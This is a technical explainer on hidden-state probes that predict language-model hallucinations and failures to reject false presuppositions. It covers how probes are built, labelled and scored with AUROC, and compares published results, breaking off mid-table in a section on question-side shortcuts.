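# Hidden-State Probes for Hallucinations and False Presuppositions in Question Answering

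## Hidden states, hallucinations and false presuppositions

A large language model nearly always responds to a question with something that looks like an answer. That answer may be wrong, with no warning to the reader. Or the question may have no answer because it rests on a false assumption, and the model responds as if the assumption were true. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict such failures from the numbers the model computes while processing the question, often before the model starts to reply.

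Research on these probes examines what the hidden state reveals about the question and the coming reply, and whether the model acts on that information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) treats these as separate matters, because an accurate probe proves that a pattern exists in the hidden states but does not show whether the model uses it. Recording hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

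### From a prompt to a hidden state

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to every token's vector. An attention step adds information from the tokens up to that point in the text. A feed-forward step adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

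h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This vector is the hidden state, and there is one for every token at every layer. Since the layers only add, the hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of all the updates so far. Some of the literature, including *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), calls it the residual stream.

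After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. That gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Qwen3-1.7B, the small open-weight model that Kazei examined most closely, has 28 layers, a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Each prompt token has 29 vectors, one from each layer plus the starting vector. Probing studies commonly keep only the last prompt token's vectors, and Kazei gives three reasons. First, attention runs only backward, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Second, a single linear step turns its final-layer vector into the scores for the first answer token, so anything a linear classifier can find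 there is available to the model's own output step. Third, the model hasn't written any of the answer yet. Once it has written "As of my knowledge cutoff", its hidden states reflect those words, and a classifier may only be detecting a refusal that has already begun.

In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a formatting token that opens the model's turn, so any information its vector contains about the question got there through attention. Kazei also had the models choose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt alone determines the reply. If a model samples tokens at random instead, the same hidden state can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

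### Presuppositions

A presupposition is information that a speaker treats as given, rather than the point the speaker is making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many triggers, which are words and constructions that carry presuppositions. A definite description such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has a prime minister. Factive verbs such as "know" and "realise" presuppose that the clause after them is true, and verbs such as "stop" presuppose that something was going on before. Similarly, "she won again" presupposes that she had won before.

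The standard test for a presupposition is whether it still follows when you negate the sentence or turn it into a question. The encyclopedia's example, "It's the knave that stole the tarts", implies both that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still imply that somebody stole the tarts, but no longer imply that the knave did something illegal.

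Some presuppositions survive negation more often than others. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) took 1,279 passages from a corpus of American English, wrote a version of each with the opposite polarity, and asked crowd workers how likely the presupposed content was to be true. Negation left the majority judgment unchanged for 96% of the sentences with temporal adverbs ("before", "after"), 73% of those with change-of-state verbs, and only 31% of those with verbs that take a clause. The 31% figure is weak evidence about factive verbs, because that group also included "say" and "think", which linguists do not generally expect to presuppose the clause after them.

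A false presupposition differs from a false assertion in how a hearer has to object. Potts (2025), in *Presupposition*, a Stanford course handout, uses the example "Sam quit smoking". If Sam still smokes, the assertion is false, and "No, he didn't" corrects it. If Sam never smoked, that reply reinforces the error, because it also implies that he used to. The hearer has to interrupt with something like "Just a second: Sam never smoked!" Often hearers don't object but accommodate, meaning they add the presupposed information to what they take as known. Potts contrasts "My dog is energetic", which anyone will accept without objection, with "My giraffe ate my homework".

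Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence with a false presupposition is itself false. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, while on Gottlob Frege's view it is neither true nor false. Peter Strawson sided with Frege in 1950, then conceded in 1964 that the verdict can depend on what the conversation is about. A similar difficulty arises in grading a model's reply, because a "no" may reject the presupposition or accept it. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) questioned models in German about invented events at party conferences. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after a Social Democrat's speech to the rival Christian Democrats. GPT-4o's reply began with "No" and explained that there had been no such speech. Another question was whether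 an audience had applauded when a politician stopped her magic show. Llama-3-8B's reply also began with "No", but then described the applause for other speakers without disputing that there had been a magic show.

A question with a false presupposition has no direct answer. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) follow earlier work by Kaplan and hold that the right response is to deny the presupposition. They collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found that roughly a quarter had false presuppositions. One user asked how power plants store current, although they don't store it. Other users made their assumptions less openly. One who asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand never stated that the blocks were strong, but the question makes little sense otherwise. What counts as a presupposition in such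 cases is debatable, and annotators sometimes disagreed.

People also miss false presuppositions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this effect a semantic illusion, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for one type of error in language models.

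### Kinds of reply and kinds of question

One question in ConfabQA, Kazei's benchmark, is who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. The correct answer is Willy Brandt, but Qwen3-1.7B answered Konrad Adenauer, with an average token probability of about 0.95. Replacing "West" with "East" makes the question unanswerable, because East Germany had no chancellor. The table gives possible replies to both questions; all except Adenauer are made up for illustration.

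| Reply | Chancellor of West Germany, 1969–1974? | Chancellor of East Germany, 1969–1974? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Willy Brandt | None exists |
| Confabulation | Konrad Adenauer | Erich Honecker |
| Refusal | "I don't know who held the office." | "I don't know who held the office." |
| Premise correction | Out of place, since the office existed | "East Germany had no chancellor." |

A confabulation is a fluent, confident wrong answer given when the model could have refused or corrected the question. A refusal here means declining to answer because no sound answer is available, unlike a safety refusal, where the model declines a dangerous request. Refusing is tolerable for both questions, but a correction is better for the person who asked about East Germany, because "I don't know" leaves their false belief in place.

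Kazei reports that Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of ConfabQA's 784 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. To label the answers, Kazei ran Qwen3-1.7B separately as a judge. The judge classed a reply that in January 2025 "there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as a refusal, and a reply that Ridley Scott had made no sequel to *Gladiator* as a wrong answer, though both replies deny something true. A stricter grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, reclassified 38 of the judge's refusals as wrong answers.

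Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly. They ask a model each question in many paraphrases and settings, and reserve the word for errors that persist through all of them without any expression of doubt. If the model answers some version of the question correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. This distinction is useful because it separates facts the model lacks from facts it fails to apply. Drawing it requires more than one reply per question, however, and Kazei records only one, so has to use the wider sense.

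*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorts questions into three states: answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, and unanswerable. The West German question was answerable but answered wrongly for Qwen3-1.7B, though it would count as answered correctly for a model that names Brandt. The East German question is unanswerable for every model. Correctness therefore depends on both the model and the question, while answerability depends only on the question. Wagner tested five models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2.5-14B, on a sample from the SelfAware benchmark. They answered most of the answerable questions wrongly, getting only 28% to 42% right.

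Wagner separates the two failures because a wrong answer is an unsuccessful attempt at a legitimate task, whereas the model should not have attempted to answer an unanswerable question. More knowledge would fix the West German error. It might also help the model object to the question about an East German chancellor, but it could not supply an answer, because East Germany had no chancellor. Some questions are unanswerable without containing a factual mistake. A void request, such as one for the largest prime number, fails because the rules of its domain exclude an answer.

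### Hallucination against the world and against a document

"Hallucination" is the broader and looser term. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. For the study of detectors, the most important distinction is between false output and output that departs from a text the model was supposed to use.

A true answer can be unfaithful to the document a model is working from. For example, the document might give 2001 as the year of Google's founding, while the model answers 1998, the correct year. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses this example and classes the answer as an intrinsic hallucination, the usual name for output that conflicts with the supplied text or has no support in it.

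*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes false output from extrinsic hallucination, which it defines as output inconsistent with the model's training data. If a model with training data up to September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the answer is out of date but matches the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. A description of a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore is an extrinsic hallucination, as is an answer that treats a non-existent thing in a question as real.

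The definition is principled but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Kazei and Wagner avoid the problem by comparing answers to factual questions with a reference answer, so their probes predict errors about the world. A detector that works on such questions may not work on summaries of a document. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on both kinds of task, using Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The ranking of the measures changed substantially from one setting to another.

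### Scoring a detector: AUROC

The usual score for a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe meant to give confabulations high scores gives three confabulations 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a confabulation with a correct answer, and the confabulation scores higher in all but one (0.4 and 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

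AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors with different scoring scales. Unlike accuracy, it is not inflated by always predicting the more common class. Kazei's judge labelled 549 replies from Qwen3-1.7B as refusals or wrong answers, and 402 of these were wrong answers. A classifier that called all 549 wrong would be 73% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives every reply the same score and ties count as half.

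A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the example flags two of the three confabulations and one of the three correct answers. If those rates held for 1,000 replies of which 100 were confabulations, the AUROC could still be 0.89, but the probe would flag about 67 confabulations and 300 correct answers, so fewer than one flag in five would be right.

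## How a hidden-state probe is built and read

Fitting a probe takes minutes once the hidden states are on disk. The slower work comes before that, when researchers choose the questions, collect answers, decide which are right, and pick one or a few of the many vectors the model computes. These choices determine what the probe's AUROC measures.

### Questions and answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. They chose question sets that their six models got right some of the time, because a probe needs many examples of both right and wrong answers. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Their main set was 60,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they saved the hidden state at the last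 prompt token, had the model answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and marked the answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

Some researchers supply the answers instead. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, paired each question with one correct and one wrong answer from a benchmark, and ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters over the combined text. This gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers without any grading. But the wrong answers are not the model's own, so the probe learns to tell true text from false text, which may be a different task from catching the model's errors. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, found a similar gap in tasks where a model works from a source text. Probes trained on errors that people had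 edited into the outputs did poorly on errors that a model had made itself.

### Labels

String matching takes the least work of any way to grade a model's answers. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) graded TriviaQA answers by a substring match with the reference. If the reference is "Willy Brandt" and an answer has to contain it, this method marks "Brandt" wrong and "Konrad Adenauer, not Willy Brandt" right. Mrykhin and Malykh told the models to answer briefly, which makes both errors less common.

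Looser matching can also cause errors by accepting wrong answers. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) accepted an answer if its score on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, was above 0.7, or if a separate model rated its meaning as close enough. If the correct answer is "He was born in 1882", the wrong answer "He was born in 1892" shares four of its five words, so it scores 0.8 and is accepted.

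Refusals also need a label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect, which is reasonable for predicting correct answers, but such labels don't train a probe to distinguish a refusal from a confabulation.

String matching doesn't work for a long answer that mixes true and false details, so researchers often use a second model as a judge. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a model's answer. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the judge caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 details were fabricated, the judge would flag about 81 of them along with about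 142 genuine ones, so most of the training examples labeled as fabricated would be true.

With enough data, a probe can average out random labelling errors, but it may learn consistent ones. Obeso and colleagues treated "insufficient information" as a sign of fabrication, so a true but obscure detail could be labelled as fabricated. A probe could then score well partly by detecting obscurity, and the AUROC won't reveal the problem if the same judge labels the test data.

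### Tokens and layers

A probe can use the hidden state at the last prompt token, at the last or second-last token of the answer, or averaged over the whole answer. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for this and tested every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. Early layers scored poorly. Scores levelled off around the middle layers, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

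Other studies roughly agree. On natural-language benchmarks, Aiersilan's best layers were mostly 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. For probes that read the state before the answer, Mrykhin and Malykh's typical best layer was 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. No fixed depth suits every model, so researchers have to repeat the search for each one.

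Trying 33 layers and reporting the highest test score can also overstate how well the probe works, because some of that score is luck. Aiersilan reports the best layer's score on test sets of only about 80 items, so small differences between those scores mean little.

### The classifier

Each example now consists of a hidden state h and a label y, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A logistic probe computes

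p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total. The total, w·h + b, is called the logit, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5. Training picks the w and b that minimise

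−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum punishes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The last term, called L2 regularisation, punishes large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

There is a simpler method that needs no optimisation. Average the hidden states that came before correct answers, average those that came before wrong answers, and subtract:

w = μ_correct − μ_wrong, b = −w·(μ_correct + μ_wrong)/2

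This is the difference-of-means direction. The choice of b puts the logit at 0 halfway between the two averages.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) before correct answers and (0, 1) before wrong ones. The difference between these averages is w = (2, 0). The point halfway between them is (1, 1), so b = −(2×1 + 0×1) = −2. A new state of (1.5, 3) has a logit of 2×1.5 + 0×3 − 2 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The second number doesn't affect the logit because its average is the same in both groups.

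The 0.73 is a true probability only if correct and wrong answers are equally common and, within each group, the two numbers vary independently, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the first number had a standard deviation of 2, the right logit would be 0.25 and the probability 0.56. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this issue by using the logit only to rank questions. They first divide it by the length of w, which gives 0.5 in this example, but the division doesn't change their AUROC.

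A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a logistic probe often has only a few thousand examples to learn from, so it can memorise its training data. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on 15,090 examples from Qwen2.5-14B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on those examples but only 0.80 on new ones. Across four models, default regularisation gave test scores of 0.79 to 0.85. Tuning the regularisation strength on the training data raised the scores to between 0.89 and 0.90.

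### Thresholds and held-out data

A system needs a threshold to act on a probe's output. The usual default is p = 0.5, and Hu and colleagues found that their detector's accuracy stayed high at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. However, how well a threshold works depends on the data. Rathmayr and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the probe flags. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 at the default threshold on a test set where 35% of responses contained errors. F1 fell to 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about 10% contained errors. The threshold therefore has to be set again when a probe is deployed where errors are rarer or more common than in its training data.

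The final score should come from examples that were not used to fit the probe, choose the layer or set the threshold, so researchers often split their data three ways. Mrykhin and Malykh used 10,000 TriviaQA questions for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 17,944 for the final test. The probe also has to run under the same conditions it was trained in. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded a model at a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

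### Reading before or after the answer

A probe on the last prompt token can flag a problem before the model writes anything, so a system can look something up or decline without generating an answer it won't use. A probe on the finished answer has more information because it reads hidden states that reflect what the model wrote, and it can distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. If the model samples its tokens at random, a probe that reads only the prompt can at best estimate the probability that the answer will be good.

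To measure how well correctness can be predicted in advance, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used TriviaQA to compute one difference-of-means direction for each of their six models. They call this the in-advance correctness direction, and they tested it on held-out TriviaQA questions and five other datasets. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
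|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

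Training the direction takes little data. About 160 questions gave a usable one, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of nearly 50,000. The direction also works on other factual questions and even on sums such as 5 plus 2, but it is close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. One possible reason is that these problems take several steps of calculation, which the model hasn't done when it finishes reading. However, when the researchers trained a separate direction on each dataset, each worked reasonably well on its own kind of question, so the failure is one of transfer.

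The direction may not represent correctness. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had lower scores than questions it got wrong, although both had the same label in training. One of the highest-scoring questions that Mistral 7B got wrong was about A. A. Milne's birth year, which it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. The highest-scoring questions answered correctly were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction tracks confidence. The scores may also partly reflect how famous the subject is.

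### Adding trainable vectors to the prompt

Mrykhin and Malykh tried to improve a linear probe by changing the model's input. Their Prompt Embedding Probe inserts a few vectors, typically three to five, among the input's token vectors. These vectors don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them and the probe's weights, but not the model's, to make the hidden state at the chosen position easier to classify. The table shows the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe after the answer, followed by that of the Prompt Embedding Probe. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

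| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The method also works before the model answers. In eight of the nine combinations, a Prompt Embedding Probe given only the question outperformed the ordinary probe given both the question and the answer. Training takes much longer, however, because every adjustment requires another pass through the model. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, it took about 27 hours.

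Some of the gain may come from comparison with a weak baseline. The ordinary linear probe used the same default regularisation that left Rathmayr and colleagues' probes badly overfitted. It also did worse on TriviaQA and GSM8K as model size increased, which is consistent with overfitting because larger models have longer hidden states. The extra vectors also alter the hidden states, so a high score shows what the model can compute with those vectors, not what its ordinary states contain.

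### What other probes read

Most probes differ more in their input than in their classifier. SAPLMA, introduced by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, established the basic design. It takes the hidden state from one layer at the last token of a statement and passes it to a small neural network, which outputs the probability that the statement is true.

Semantic entropy probes, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, use similar hidden states but are trained to predict a different target, semantic entropy. To compute it, you sample several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If all ten answers mean Willy Brandt, the entropy is zero. The probe predicts this entropy from a single hidden state. Training it requires no labels for right and wrong answers, but the probe will miss an error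 that the model repeats every time.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the changes in hidden states between layers. It estimates whether each change came mainly from the layer's attention step or its feed-forward step. To do this, it compares how much attention a token gives to each token in the text with how far the layer's update points towards those tokens' hidden states. A close match suggests that the change came mainly from attention, while a poor match suggests the feed-forward step, where much of the model's knowledge is thought to be stored. The probe averages these match scores over tokens to get one number per layer, and a small network classifies the resulting list.

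HARP, the detector by Hu and colleagues, starts from the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. Some directions in the space of hidden states have almost no effect on those scores. HARP keeps only these directions, about 5% of the total, and uses a small network to score every token from them. The answer's score is the highest of these token scores. Hu and colleagues call this part of the space the "reasoning subspace". Their experiments show that it helps to detect errors and hardly affects the next token, but not that it holds reasoning. They didn't compare HARP with an ordinary supervised probe on the whole hidden state, so it's hard to say how much the projection adds. Their result qualifies Kazei's argument that whatever a linear probe finds in the final layer is available to the model's output step, because a probe can find information there that the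 output step barely uses.

A single score is too coarse for a long answer. Obeso and colleagues score every token as the model writes it, then give each name or date the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only one part of it, perhaps the last two digits of "2002". Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, work with whole claims instead. According to Shin's 2026 seminar slides on the paper, a second model splits the answer into single claims, an automatic fact-checker labels them for training, and the probe reads a hidden state for each claim. Han and colleagues tested models of up to 405 billion parameters and report results competitive with methods that need many sampled answers, with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

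| Probe | What it reads | Models | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | State at the end of the text | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | 0.69–0.82 |
| Semantic entropy probe | State before or after the answer | Same | Same | 0.64–0.78 |
| ICR Probe | Updates at every layer | Same | Same | 0.73–0.84 |
| HARP | Directions with little effect on the next token | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | NQ Open, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, TyDiQA | 0.84–0.93 |
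| Obeso and colleagues' linear probe | Every token of a long answer | Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers | 0.87 |

Only the top three rows, all from Zhang and colleagues, are directly comparable. The ICR Probe doesn't always score highest in their tests; SAPLMA beat it on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. In Obeso and colleagues' test, a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored 0.71. They raised their own probe's score from 0.87 to 0.90 by also training small additions to the model's weights, which slightly changes the model being monitored.

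### Observer models

Probing the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer requires that model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems. The probe can instead use the hidden states of an observer model, a separate open-weight model that only reads the finished text. Han and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues both report that their probes can be used this way.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters read a source text followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or didn't. The probe's F1 was 0.97 to 0.99 on news articles and 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut. OpenAI models were prompted to write the false sentences, so the near-perfect news scores may reflect features of that generated text more than an ability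 to detect naturally occurring errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues ran a harder test on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses by six models that had been given documents to work from, in which people marked every unsupported passage. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters as observers, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. In a smaller comparison, averaging the hidden states over the response gave 0.73 to 0.80, against 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-last token. The last token before the response gave 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the observer had not yet processed any of the response.

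They also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This method reached only 0.42 to 0.73. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap, but the result suggests that the hidden states hold a good deal of information that the model's stated verdict doesn't reflect.

An observer's hidden states can show that a text conflicts with a document or with what the observer has learned, but not whether the author was unsure. When Mrykhin and Malykh used one model's probe on another model's TriviaQA answers, the best detector was typically the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even for answers that a different model had written. An ordinary probe that reads a finished answer therefore probably detects partly the model's assessment of the text, rather than how the answer was produced. A probe on the last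 prompt token avoids this problem because there is no answer to assess yet.

### How much one direction explains

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether elaborate designs do better than an ordinary logistic probe. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B over supplied answers from three datasets: TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, and the dialogue sets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. A strongly regularised logistic probe on the best layer averaged 0.952. They also built twelve alternatives, including designs that tracked changes across layers, joined several layers together, or translated hidden states into vocabulary scores. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth only aligns one dataset with another, so it has no comparable score. A small neural network on the same hidden states came within 0.002 of the logistic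 probe in every case, so allowing a curved boundary did not help.

The twelve alternatives were simplified designs for testing particular ideas, and some discarded most of the hidden state. Several published detectors also did badly in the same study, including the ICR Probe at 0.578, but they were designed for answers a model generates itself. The result is good evidence that a linear probe is hard to beat on supplied answers, but weaker evidence about anything else.

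Lee and colleagues also tested a single direction, the difference of means, which scored 0.834 alone, against 0.928 for a logistic probe without regularisation. It therefore accounts for 78% of the probe's improvement over guessing, which supports a more modest claim than theirs that this direction dominates the signal. When they removed it from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499.

The fall to chance follows almost automatically from the algebra. Removing the difference between two averages makes them equal, and a logistic probe's best weights are then all zero. So the fall to chance doesn't mean that the other directions were useless.

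The two-number example shows why. Suppose the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, so they tend to rise and fall together. In the state (1.5, 3), the second number is 2 above average, so the first should be about 1.6 above its group's average. That would be 3.6 for a correct answer and 1.6 for a wrong one. It is actually 1.5, so the answer is almost certainly wrong, although the difference-of-means probe gave it a 73% chance of being correct. The best linear probe here has weights of about (5.6, −4.4). Using the second number raises the AUROC from 0.92 for the difference of means to 0.99, even though the second number alone would give 0.5, no better than chance.

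The real hidden states seem to behave similarly. When Lee and colleagues used a method that accounts for such correlations, the average rose from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap to the logistic probe's 0.952. So the difference of means is the largest part of the signal, and much of the rest comes from using the other numbers to cancel noise.

A direction found with supplied answers may not carry over to a model's own answers. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied a direction found with supplied TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues were able to predict a model's own errors with a difference of means, but they computed it from questions the model had answered itself.

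## What hidden states add beyond the question's wording and the model's confidence

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything the model has computed about its own knowledge. Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous events of the 1990s, and the other half are about events after the model's training data ends. The model will get most of the old questions right and most of the new ones wrong, so a probe that picks up the year will score well. A program that searches each question for "2025" will also score well, without using a language model.

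*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes question-side information, which is the same for every model, from model-side information, such as whether this particular model has learned the fact. A lot of question-side information predicts errors. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains, so a probe can often predict the outcome from the topic alone. The question's format also helps, because a guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and almost none on an open one. A probe can also learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, if the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark "mathematics" wrong.

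A probe that detects topics can still be useful, because if a model is bad at history, it makes sense to distrust its history answers. But the probe will raise false alarms on the history questions the model can answer, and the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model has an internal signal of being wrong.

### Subtracting a baseline

To find out how much a probe contributes, researchers train a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only the wording of the question, and subtract:

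added value = probe's score − best baseline's score

Both classifiers have to use the same training and test splits, because otherwise one might have had an easier test. Seo and colleagues use a similar subtraction to estimate model-side information, and conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on shortcuts in the question.

A weak baseline makes any probe look good, and no baseline can rule out every shortcut. Kazei also measured how much a probe gains from choosing its best layer, by shuffling the labels to remove any real signal. The best layer still beat a word-based baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one shuffle out of twenty. A gain of about one point is therefore very weak evidence that hidden states add anything.

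Another approach is to use misleadingly worded questions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for a different property, the capabilities a query requires. On 220 deceptively worded queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted capability 79% of the time, against about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. Hidden states can therefore contain information that these text classifiers miss, but the result doesn't show whether that includes information about errors.

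### When the input contains the answer

The most damaging shortcut is a prompt that includes the true answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. All 22 were run on Llama-3.3-70B, and four of them were also run on 11 other models. The 12 models range from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The paper reports that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. In the other two, the model writes its own response and a person or an automated judge labels it afterwards.

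Their control is a text-similarity score. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more, and measures the cosine similarity between that list and the reference answer's. If the reference is "Willy Brandt", then "Willy Brandt" scores 1 and "Konrad Adenauer" scores 0. The score uses no hidden states, so if it works well on a dataset, that dataset's labels can be predicted from the text. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for this baseline and the two most consistent probes, SAPLMA (described earlier) and DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce DRIFT, a logistic probe on the differences between four upper layers.

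| Dataset | Answer in the prompt? | Text baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal (case law) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
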